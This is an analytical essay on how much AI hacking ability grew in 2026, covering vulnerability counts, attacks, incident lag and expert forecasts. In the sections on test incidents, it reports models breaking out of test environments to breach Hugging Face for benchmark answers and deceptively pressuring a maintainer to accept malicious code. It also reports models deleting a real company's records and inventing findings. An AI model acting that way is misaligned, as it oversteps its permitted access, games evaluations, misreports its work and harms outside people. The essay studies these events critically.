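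Even so, the 62.4% amounts to 1,094 serious flaws in a few months, and accuracy has clearly improved. Curl ended its bug bounty because it received so many bogus AI-written reports, but Stenberg says these have been practically gone since the spring. Extra spending alone can't explain that, since running an unreliable model more often only produces more bad reports. Better models and scaffolds that test the models' claims could both have contributed.

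### Showcased flaws and sealed findings

Carlini and colleagues found thousands of flaws but described only three in detail, and those three weren't typical. The OpenBSD flaw was the most serious result of a thousand runs. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time, so the researchers couldn't give details of them. Mozilla published a dozen bug reports and called its selection "somewhat arbitrary".

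A bigger search also tends to produce more impressive examples, even with the same model. If one flaw in a thousand is remarkable, a team that finds 100 will probably have no remarkable ones, while a team that finds 10,000 will have about ten. A flaw's age can mislead too, since a flaw can go unnoticed for 27 years without anyone looking hard for it. Wiblin replies that others might have found the OpenBSD flaw "but they didn't!" That carries some weight because the code is so heavily reviewed, but it would carry more if other teams had spent $20,000 searching it with older models.

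In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic's partial remedy is to publish hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. Anthropic publishes the hash while the flaw is still secret, and the document once disclosure is safe. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding in the meantime.

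Anthropic has since reported many more flaws, and maintainers have fixed some of them. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

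By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and the findings had received 230 CVEs. The dashboard listed 95 of these publicly, including flaws in OpenSSL, the PostgreSQL database and the Linux kernel. In April, VulnCheck had found only one CVE explicitly credited to Glasswing.

In May, Anthropic could fairly say that its usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun, but that no longer explains the low number of patches. Even if all 629 patched flaws were among the 1,596 it had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of that group in over five months. Some repairs go unannounced and many maintainers are overwhelmed, so the figure is better evidence about the people doing the repairs than about the model. Still, it means that independent confirmation is arriving slowly.

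The ledger of hashes also has gaps. It had 7,349 entries in November, so most of the 37,966 candidates have no public commitment. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. Garrity found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard's figure was 421, and that it had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones. A withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash. Withdrawn entries stay visible, so outsiders can count them.

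Hashes can prove that Anthropic had a finding, but not how many runs it took or how much the search cost. If Anthropic published both numbers for each project it scans, outsiders could begin to distinguish the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget.

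## Attacks and harm outside the laboratory

A software flaw harms nobody until someone exploits it, so many sceptics judge AI's hacking ability by the attacks that have happened. They argue that attacks would have surged if that ability had leapt in 2026. Companies have released very capable models to the public, including GPT-5.5 in the spring, and no catastrophe has followed. The sceptics conclude that the leap was small or never happened.

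*Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a similar view. It calls autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational" and argues that AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without creating new kinds.

An event that didn't happen can be good evidence, but only if it probably would have happened had the leap been real.

### What six quiet months are worth

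Suppose someone thinks at first that a leap is as likely as not. Suppose also that without a leap there would be no AI-driven catastrophe in the six months after a release, and that with one the chance of a catastrophe in that time is c. If six months pass quietly, the chance that the leap was real becomes

(1 − c) / (2 − c)

If c is 80%, the probability falls from 50% to 17%, and the sceptic has a strong case. But a value that high assumes that attackers get the model, start using it immediately, and leave traces that investigators link to AI. The table drops these assumptions one at a time and halves c at each step. All the numbers are invented.

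| Assumption | c | Chance that the leap was real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stands in the way | 80% | 17% |
| Safeguards halve the risk | 40% | 38% |
| Preparation delays half of what remains beyond six months | 20% | 44% |
| Attackers' attachment to familiar methods halves it again | 10% | 47% |
| Investigators miss AI's part half the time | 5% | 49% |

By the last row, the quiet months provide almost no evidence against a leap. The order of the rows is arbitrary, and whichever obstacle comes first seems to matter most. A sceptic can dispute any of these halvings, and some of the obstacles are already weakening. Safeguards, for instance, do little to restrain open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones. Attackers are also learning. If c climbed back to 40% for each half-year, a quiet 2027 would lower the chance of a leap from 49% to about 25%.

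Ordinary attacks are common enough to count, so a surge in them would be a more sensitive test than a catastrophe. There may have been one. *Google claims it's seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (Maxam, 2026) reports that zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker hasn't yet fixed, peaked at 22 in August 2026, compared with at least eight a month in 2025. This is a second-hand figure, and comparing the highest month of one year with a minimum for another exaggerates any rise.

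### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case of attackers using AI is older than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

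Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this, and security researchers complained that they couldn't check it. According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces an attacker leaves. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that defenders need these traces to tell whether the campaign hit them too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really speeded up.

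Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. He conceded that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part of the operation, and had reviewed Claude's results before it continued. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic," he told CyberScoop. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

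Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of Claude's activity, which peaked at several requests a second. A program working at that speed will account for most of the activity even if people make the few decisions that matter, so the figure is easy to misread. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

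Retelling can exaggerate such a case further. CyberScoop's article, although sceptical, says the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of breaches, so a victim count taken from the article would be several times too high.

Even allowing for the doubts, attackers quickly changed how they work. Klein said that in March 2025 they were still copying and pasting from chatbots. Six months later, one group had Claude running much of an operation under supervision. Part of that change came from a new product, Claude Code, rather than a more capable model.

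Later reports describe attackers doing more with AI, though in each case a person decided to attack. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to do far more than one person otherwise could but, according to CSIS, still directed every stage. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that the company believed AI had helped to develop. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack before it spread. By September, CyberInsider (2026) had reported Google's finding that one criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

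### Models that attacked real systems during tests

That stopped being true in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from end to end over a weekend. The company had recovered more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It didn't know who was responsible or which model they had used, and it reported the attack to the police.

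Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, the exploit benchmark, with their safeguards reduced. The models broke out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the technical report OpenAI released in August, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, with the research model doing most of this.

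For the dispute about capability, this is the most informative incident on record. The usual objection to tests on simulated networks is that nobody defends them, but Hugging Face, a working company, had a security team and AI-based detection, which caught the intruder only after it had got a long way in. The victim and the culprit also gave separate accounts that agree on the essentials, which almost never happens after a crime. The incident is much weaker evidence about criminals, who don't have that research model and can't normally switch off a closed model's safeguards. For five days, though, a reasonable observer would have taken it for the criminal attack that forecasters had warned about.

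A second case came to light at the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious incident, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

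This attempt is better evidence of what the model would try to do than of how well it hacks. It failed because a person was suspicious. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and the developers' safeguards off, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem that the task had no permitted solution, but the model sometimes behaved the same way when the prompt was correct.

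Anthropic (2026) describes four more incidents in which its models got into real systems during tests that should have been cut off from the internet. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records.

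First accounts of an incident are often wrong about why a model acted, even when the company has everything the model wrote. Anthropic, for example, first said that the models had acted because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after finding that Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made the signs of a real network clearer, and stopped only when the signs were unmistakable.

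We know about these cases because developers and evaluators, unlike criminals, keep transcripts and chose to publish. The public record therefore overrepresents accidents by responsible organisations, and it can't show how often attackers use the same abilities.

### How most intrusions begin

The best source on attacks and harm outside the laboratory is the record of ordinary breaches. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes an annual report on the intrusions it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations from 2025.

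| How the intruder got in | Share of intrusions in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in software | 32% |
| Deceiving someone by telephone | 11% |
| Using access left by an earlier intruder | 10% |
| Deceiving someone by email | 6% |

Exploits have led this list for six years in a row, starting in 2020, well before ChatGPT. But about two-thirds of intrusions begin some other way, so if AI doubled the number that begin with an exploit and changed nothing else, the total would rise by only 32%. Attackers who already get in with a phone call or a stolen password have little reason to learn a new method, which is why the table of invented numbers above includes a row for habit.

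Kutscher also reports that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of about seven days before the patch was released. Kutscher concludes that attackers now routinely attack before a patch is available, but an average alone can't establish that. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after, the average is still about seven days before, even though the patch came first in nine of the ten cases. The figure also combines attacks that require different skills. To attack before a patch exists, an attacker must know of a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed. Once the patch is released, it reveals the flaw, and the remaining work is mostly exploit development.

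Whatever the average means exactly, it fell below zero before Mythos Preview existed, so Mythos Preview can't have caused the drop. Earlier, weaker models might have contributed, but Mandiant doesn't consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches, and attributes the great majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another taking over to steal data or demand a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median handover took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the fall to closer cooperation between the groups, with the first now often installing the second's tools in advance. Without that explanation, the change could easily be credited to AI.

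Mandiant sells help with breaches and sees only the organisations that hire it. It has a commercial interest in making threats look new and serious, so its statement that AI was not to blame for 2025's breaches deserves more trust than an alarming one would. CSIS quotes a report from another vendor, CrowdStrike, that attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. This figure calls for more caution, because the count can rise even if the total number of attacks doesn't. If a group that makes 100 attacks a year starts drafting its emails with a chatbot, the count can go up by 100. CSIS adds that most of the attacks used existing methods.

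None of these figures covers 2026, when AI's hacking ability grew fastest. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous groups of agents. This is a judgement about the trend and doesn't measure its speed. It also comes from a company that sells both AI and protection against it.

### The outages of November 2026

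Sceptics draw too much from the absence of attacks, while other people believe AI was involved in events that weren't attacks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists a series of outages in November. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On the 13th, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on the 16th, and on the 17th Apple's services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

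On 18 November, Mathis (2026) assumed that AI had a role in the outages, asking in the title *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* Two weeks later, Goldstein (2026) still mentioned AI in the headline *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, but with a question mark, and the line directly below stated that the outages weren't attacks.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said that AI had not caused the outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI was indirectly connected to one of the five failures. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and the director of national intelligence said that the NSA's systems failed to restart after the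 agency patched the flaws. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident that became public that month, but nobody has said who they were or whether they used AI.

Five large failures in one week could be a coincidence, because random events cluster. Suppose newsworthy outages happen 60 times a year, independently of one another. An average week then has about one, and any given week has less than a 1% chance of five or more, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 29%. The true rate of outages may be lower, which would make the cluster more surprising. However, coverage of some failures also makes others more likely to be reported. After the first failures had made headlines, the list grew to include a sign-in problem at the hotel chain Marriott, which would hardly have been national news in a quiet week.

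A cluster of real attacks, such as a month with unusually many breaches, is evidence about AI only if investigators find that attackers used AI in the individual cases, or if the increase is larger than chance and publicity would produce.

### How far incidents lag behind ability

Even a perfect count of AI attacks would be out of date, because it takes time for attackers to get a model and learn to use it, for victims to notice an attack, and for investigators to work out what happened and publish their findings.

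The full account of the Hugging Face break-in came out about as quickly as can be expected for such an incident. Both companies cooperated and one had the models' own records, yet OpenAI published its full account nearly six weeks after the first disclosure. According to Axios, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, before the break-in, and staff decided the test could continue.

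Anthropic took far longer to discover one of its four incidents, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and the company found it only after coming across further transcripts in August. Anthropic therefore did not know about the break-in in April, when people were arguing over whether the abilities of Mythos Preview, the model's successor, would matter outside the laboratory.

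Spies try to stay hidden, so their intrusions take even longer to discover. In Kutscher's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, but for espionage the median was 122 days, and one kind of malicious software stayed in place for almost 400. A spy who broke in on 1 October 2026, around the time GPT-6 Astra arrived, would be discovered on 31 January 2027 at the espionage median, or in November 2027 after 400 days. These figures are too short because they leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

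The faster ability grows, the more the lag matters. If AISI's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Someone who judges AI by attacks from a year ago is then judging models that could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as today's models can. Incident data can therefore lead careful, well-informed people to underestimate AI even if they have no bias about exponential growth.

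Attacks outside the laboratory provide a minimum estimate of what AI can do. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI can succeed against real companies as well as simulated ones. But such attacks can't establish the upper limit of AI's capabilities or how quickly those capabilities double, because the number of attacks depends as much on attackers' choices as on what models can do.

The lag also cannot explain a lack of evidence forever. If better models are giving attackers more exploits, the share of Mandiant's cases that begin with an exploit should rise clearly above 32% in its reports on 2026 and 2027, unless defenders repair flaws fast enough to cancel the gain. If the share stays where it is while capable open-weight models are available to everyone, the sceptics' argument will be much stronger than it is now.

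## What security experts say, and how to weigh it

Attacks come to light months after models gain the abilities that make them possible, so people who have used the newest models, and maintainers who receive the bug reports, may know things that incident counts don't yet reflect. Security experts have said a great deal about AI since March 2026, and those who seem to disagree sharply are often answering different questions: what a model can do, how much better it is than earlier models, and how much harm it will cause. For example, someone can consistently believe that Claude Mythos Preview writes excellent exploits, that its predecessors were nearly as good, and that crime will hardly change.

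### Practitioners

*Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) appeared eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It reports a conversation with three well-known figures at the RSA Conference, a security trade show in San Francisco. Kevin Mandia founded Mandiant and, more recently, the AI security company Armadin. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, is now security chief at Corridor. Morgan Adamski was executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. They expected two to three years of upheaval because AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Mandia called it "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two".

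Stamos made the forecast that is easiest to check, because it has a date. He said that the discovery of flaws had "gone exponential", but that turning them into attacks that get past the protections of modern processors had not. He gave no doubling time, so "exponential" here is a figure of speech. He thought AI might be able to produce such attacks on demand in "six months or a year". That autumn GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves the standard protections switched on. Stamos was right, at least for flaws in one browser component, and the ability arrived near the early end of his range.

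Mandia's most striking claim is harder to assess. He told Otto that Armadin's AI agents could evade a company's detection software in under an hour. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between two recent OpenAI models, and Britain's NCSC still calls AI attacks noisy. A specialised system might do better than either suggests, but Mandia has a commercial interest in the claim because Armadin is his company.

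Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has changed his view of AI bug reports over the year. In early 2026 he was still complaining about "shitty reports", according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. In May, after the scan that found a single minor flaw, he made the remark about marketing that sceptics like to repeat. They less often repeat a later passage on the same page, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), which calls AI tools "significantly better" at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser and adds, "All modern AI models are good at this now." By the autumn he was arguing with people who told him to ignore AI-written reports. He no longer calls such reports slop, because most are accurate, and describes curl's new problem as "high volume, high quality".

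He has never used Mythos Preview. He signed a contract for access and waited for weeks, but in the end somebody else ran the scan and sent him the results. His account is therefore weak evidence of the best the model can do, but he can speak reliably about what reaches a maintainer, because he sees the bad reports as well as the good ones.

### AI company staff

Willison quotes Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, as saying in the company's video about Project Glasswing that he had found more bugs "in the last couple of weeks" than in the rest of his life combined. Carlini used the model directly and has the skill to judge its output. But he was comparing working by hand with directing a model, so his remark is weak evidence of how much the models had improved. Many researchers could have said something similar after two weeks with the previous model, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic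 had already credited with finding more than 500 serious flaws.

A less famous remark by Carlini bears more directly on the speed of progress. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he recalled that for a long time he could only attack AI models, because they were "too dumb" to help with security work. Within the previous six months to a year, he said, they had become good enough to find bugs that people care about. Unlike his line from the video, this remark includes a starting point, an end point and a rough interval.

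AI company staff also testify to legislatures. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime in the United States, so testimony there about facts, such as whether an attack took place, deserves more trust than a promotional video. The penalty doesn't apply to sincere opinions and forecasts, which make up most statements about the pace of AI.

### Official bodies

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, published in NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected the most advanced models to "exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Few official statements come closer to claiming that observers underestimate AI, but the agencies named no event that would show they were wrong.

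Some headlines added predictions to the Five Eyes agencies' warning. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) put such attacks in the future, although Anthropic had detected one the previous September. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* made an even stronger claim. Yet in a sentence quoted by Computer Weekly, the agencies said only that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months". A company could fully address that warning by redoing its risk assessment twice a year.

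The NCSC's statements over the following months are more informative because they can be compared with one another. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the discoveries. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI.

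The November statements are consistent with each other if attackers were using AI mostly on old weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes criminals combining cheap open models with software built for testing defences, and finding things like forgotten keys in minutes. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new and that the activity was easy to detect. Sceptics had asked to see a surge, and this is still the first official sign that one may have begun. Martin's report includes no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown.

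The strongest wording is in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December after OpenAI's models solved the "Zero Energy" range. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency's judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its recommended standards. The NCSC added that the result "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027 and thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

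The NCSC sells nothing, but it has reasons to warn early. Its job is to persuade organisations to patch their systems, and people will blame it more for a late warning than for an early one. Its December judgement about ability also depends largely on AISI's test, which used a range that the NCSC had helped to design, so the two bodies provide roughly one piece of evidence about what the models can do. The November report of attacks is separate evidence because it is based on real incidents that organisations had reported to the NCSC.

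### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, responded within days of the April announcement. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he wrote that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" and acknowledged that he had never used it. He pointed readers to Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity, and quoted an unnamed friend in the field who said the announcement "smells overhyped". The friend hadn't yet read all the documents, but asked a good question about the conditions under which the model found these flaws and how much people helped.

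Marcus then made a fuller case in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing, the defence that confines an attack to one part of a system, turned off; that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting; and that the new model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He is right about sandboxing, and this limits what the Firefox exploits show. His claim of incremental progress looks weaker, since Epoch AI later put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly because of its exploits.

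The computer scientist Cal Newport also saw only incremental progress. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he noted that the score on CyberGym, a well-known benchmark, had risen from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview. About 5% of CyberGym's tasks are faulty, so a perfect model would score about 95%. Opus 4.6 fell 28.4 points short of that and Mythos Preview 11.9. The newer model therefore eliminated more than half of the avoidable failures, which is hard to call a small gain when scores are nearing the ceiling.

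Other sceptics accept that the model is capable but doubt how much harm it will do. In *The myths of Mythos*, an essay for the think tank CEPA, James Lewis argues that the model lowers the cost of hacking, but that the leading cyber powers have probably had similar capabilities for years and already succeed so often that cheaper attacks will gain them little. He expects the main beneficiaries to be criminals and countries without skilled hackers of their own, and predicts a surge in crime but no existential threat. Outsiders can't check his comparison, because what intelligence agencies could do before 2026 is secret. The comparison also implies that AI is very capable, since those states employ thousands of hackers to achieve what Lewis says a model now makes cheap. Lewis adds that states may plant hidden code for later use, in which case the full damage would not be visible at first.

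*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) is a Reuters analysis based on interviews with practitioners in May. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the official reaction went beyond the evidence. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said, "Our adversaries have gotten really good without AI." Anthony Grieco of Cisco said the model scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, provided they had the computing power and the right software around it.

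An experienced researcher with early access told Reuters anonymously that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". AISLE's discoveries in 2025 also suggest that Mythos Preview was less of a leap than it seemed and that the alarm in April came late. Evans spoke of "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers", and on this evidence, the people furthest from the work had underestimated AI the most.

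### How their forecasts have done

The best way to judge experts is to check their past predictions, but few of these statements were precise enough to score. The NCSC's judgments are easier to score because British intelligence assessments define their terms numerically. "Highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, and "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to 50%. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more attackers the ability to break in. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers.

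| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NCSC: AI tools will spread the ability to break in | Happening, by the NCSC's own account |
| Stamos, March: sophisticated exploits on demand in six to twelve months | Reached on one benchmark by the autumn |
| Marcus, April: probably not as bad as Anthropic says | Right so far about catastrophe, too low on exploits |
| Reuters's practitioners, May: no immediate jump in what attackers can do | Largely held up |
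| Five Eyes, June: transformation within months | Record patching and more AI-assisted attacks, but no agreed test |
| Lewis: more crime, no existential threat | A rise has begun, of unknown size |

Security experts who warned about AI's abilities have been more accurate about those abilities than experts who doubted the harm, but less accurate about the harm. A reader who trusts either group on both questions will therefore be wrong about one of them.

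Marcus had not changed his mind by June, when Anthropic put a version with extra safeguards on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he observed that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped. Both could be true even if hacking ability had improved greatly. Stenberg did change his mind, but about the quality of AI reports in general. In November he still found the flaws reported in Anthropic's latest batch so trivial that curl might leave the company's scanning service.

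### What a single statement is worth

An expert's statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. This is why direct access to a model, relevant skill and financial interest all matter. Someone who has never used the model will often say the same thing whether or not it is good, and so will someone who has used it but can't tell a serious flaw from a harmless one.

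Suppose a company selling protection against AI attacks would announce a leap in AI hacking 95% of the time if there had been one, and 80% of the time if there had not. A reader who initially thought a leap was 50% likely would then think it 54% likely after the announcement. Even if the company is sincere, its announcement is weak evidence because it would probably have made one without a leap.

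Now suppose that a maintainer known for complaining about AI would praise it 60% of the time if it had become useful, and 5% of the time if it had not. Praise from that maintainer raises the reader's probability from 50% to 92%. This is why Stenberg's change of mind counts for more than another warning from a security company. He had ended a bug bounty because of AI reports, and admitting that they were now good only made more work for him. The same reasoning applies to critics. Another sceptical essay from Marcus changes a careful reader's view about as little as another alarming interview with a vendor, but a concession from either would change it a lot.

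A critic's change of mind is still evidence to treat with some care. Such changes make good stories, so readers hear about them and seldom about the critics, possibly many more, who looked again and saw no reason to change. People also change their minds because their colleagues have, as some AI forecasters may have done in the autumn of 2026. Stenberg's case is unusually clear because he can point to a change in the reports he received himself.

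### Ten statements from one briefing

A long list of worried experts is strong evidence only if they learned what they know separately. Suppose a developer briefs ten officials about a new model, and is three times as likely to give this briefing if its claims are true as if they are false. All ten officials then repeat the claims in public. Each was 90% likely to do so if the claims were true and 85% likely if they were false, because an official who knew they were false might have kept quiet. As before, the reader starts out thinking the claims are 50% likely to be true.

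| What the reader hears | Odds that the claims are true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One official from the briefing | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| All ten officials from the briefing | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| Ten officials with separate evidence, each as good as the first | about 105,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

The nine extra statements add eight percentage points. If the officials had each tested the model, the same ten statements would have been conclusive.

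Official warnings do rely on developers in this way. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* cites Anthropic for the claim that the model can write exploits, but states as fact that the model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. That figure also came from Anthropic, though a reader who sees it on a government website will probably think it has a second, official source.

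Sceptics also count the same evidence more than once. Newport lists several experts who had played down Mythos Preview, including Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Stanislav Fort of AISLE. Fort had reported AISLE's test of small open models, and Delangue had said that such models recovered much of the same analysis. A reader pointed out in the comments that Delangue was quoting Fort's experiment. Marcus had in turn quoted Delangue. On this point, all three therefore rely on one heavily assisted test by AISLE, which has a rival product.

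### Who speaks and who stays silent

Even independent experts can give a misleading picture if only some of them speak publicly. Suppose 100 security teams try a new model and half are impressed. If 40% of the impressed teams and 5% of the others share their opinions publicly, readers will hear from 20 enthusiasts and two or three doubters, and will think that specialists are nearly unanimous.

Nondisclosure agreements can produce this gap, because they stop testers from publishing disappointing results, while developers gladly give permission for praise. The early user who told Reuters that AI bug-finding was old news did so anonymously. Wiblin noticed that banks, governments and software firms with inside information were behaving as though Anthropic's claims were true, but he allowed that secrecy, or a wish to stay on good terms with the company, might explain this.

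Selection also affects which outsiders are heard. People without access are free to say what they like, and a journalist writing about hype will look for someone to call it hype. So the public argument is often between insiders whose claims nobody can verify and outsiders who lack the access to test them. Stenberg avoided this problem in July by publishing the full report of the curl scan so that anyone could judge it.

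Insiders' actions are harder to distort than their statements. Reuters reported that bank staff were repairing scores of weaknesses in their systems that May. Banks may praise a supplier to be polite, but they are unlikely to spend weeks of engineers' time on repairs for that reason. The repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real, but weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found them.

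### "Almost any computer on Earth"

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Wiblin (2026) said in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* that the company had built an AI that "can break into almost any computer on Earth". The episode's introduction called the model better at breaking into computers "than any human alive", although Anthropic had made an exception for the most skilled humans. The columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Newport quotes, wrote in the *New York Times* that releasing the model to the public would let every criminal and terrorist group hack any major infrastructure system.

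Nobody in this sequence made anything up. Wiblin has since explained the reasoning behind the line. He reasoned that the model could apparently find major unknown flaws in every important system Anthropic had tried it on. Top state hacking groups can do that too, and with effort they can break into any ordinary person's or company's devices. So the model could probably do the same, given enough time, computing power and help from Anthropic's staff. Each step is plausible, but the sentence people remember leaves out "with effort", "probably" and the staff's help. The argument also moves from finding flaws to breaking into devices.

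One of the video's statistics also lost its context. Wiblin said that Opus 4.6 could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview 72% of the time. The critical essay *Against credulous AI hype* points out that the high rate depended on two particular bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. The improvement was still real, since 4.4% is several times the 1% that Opus 4.6 managed with the easy bugs included. But a listener who heard "72%" would have imagined a model that could exploit most bugs.

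Wiblin later withdrew his claim about almost any computer and wrote that he wished he had never made it. He gave three reasons. Apple's iPhone software is so well protected that only the best state-level attackers have shown they can break into it remotely. Anthropic had not published enough to show that the model could get into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines. And the model might find serious flaws in all of them without being able to combine enough of them to get in.

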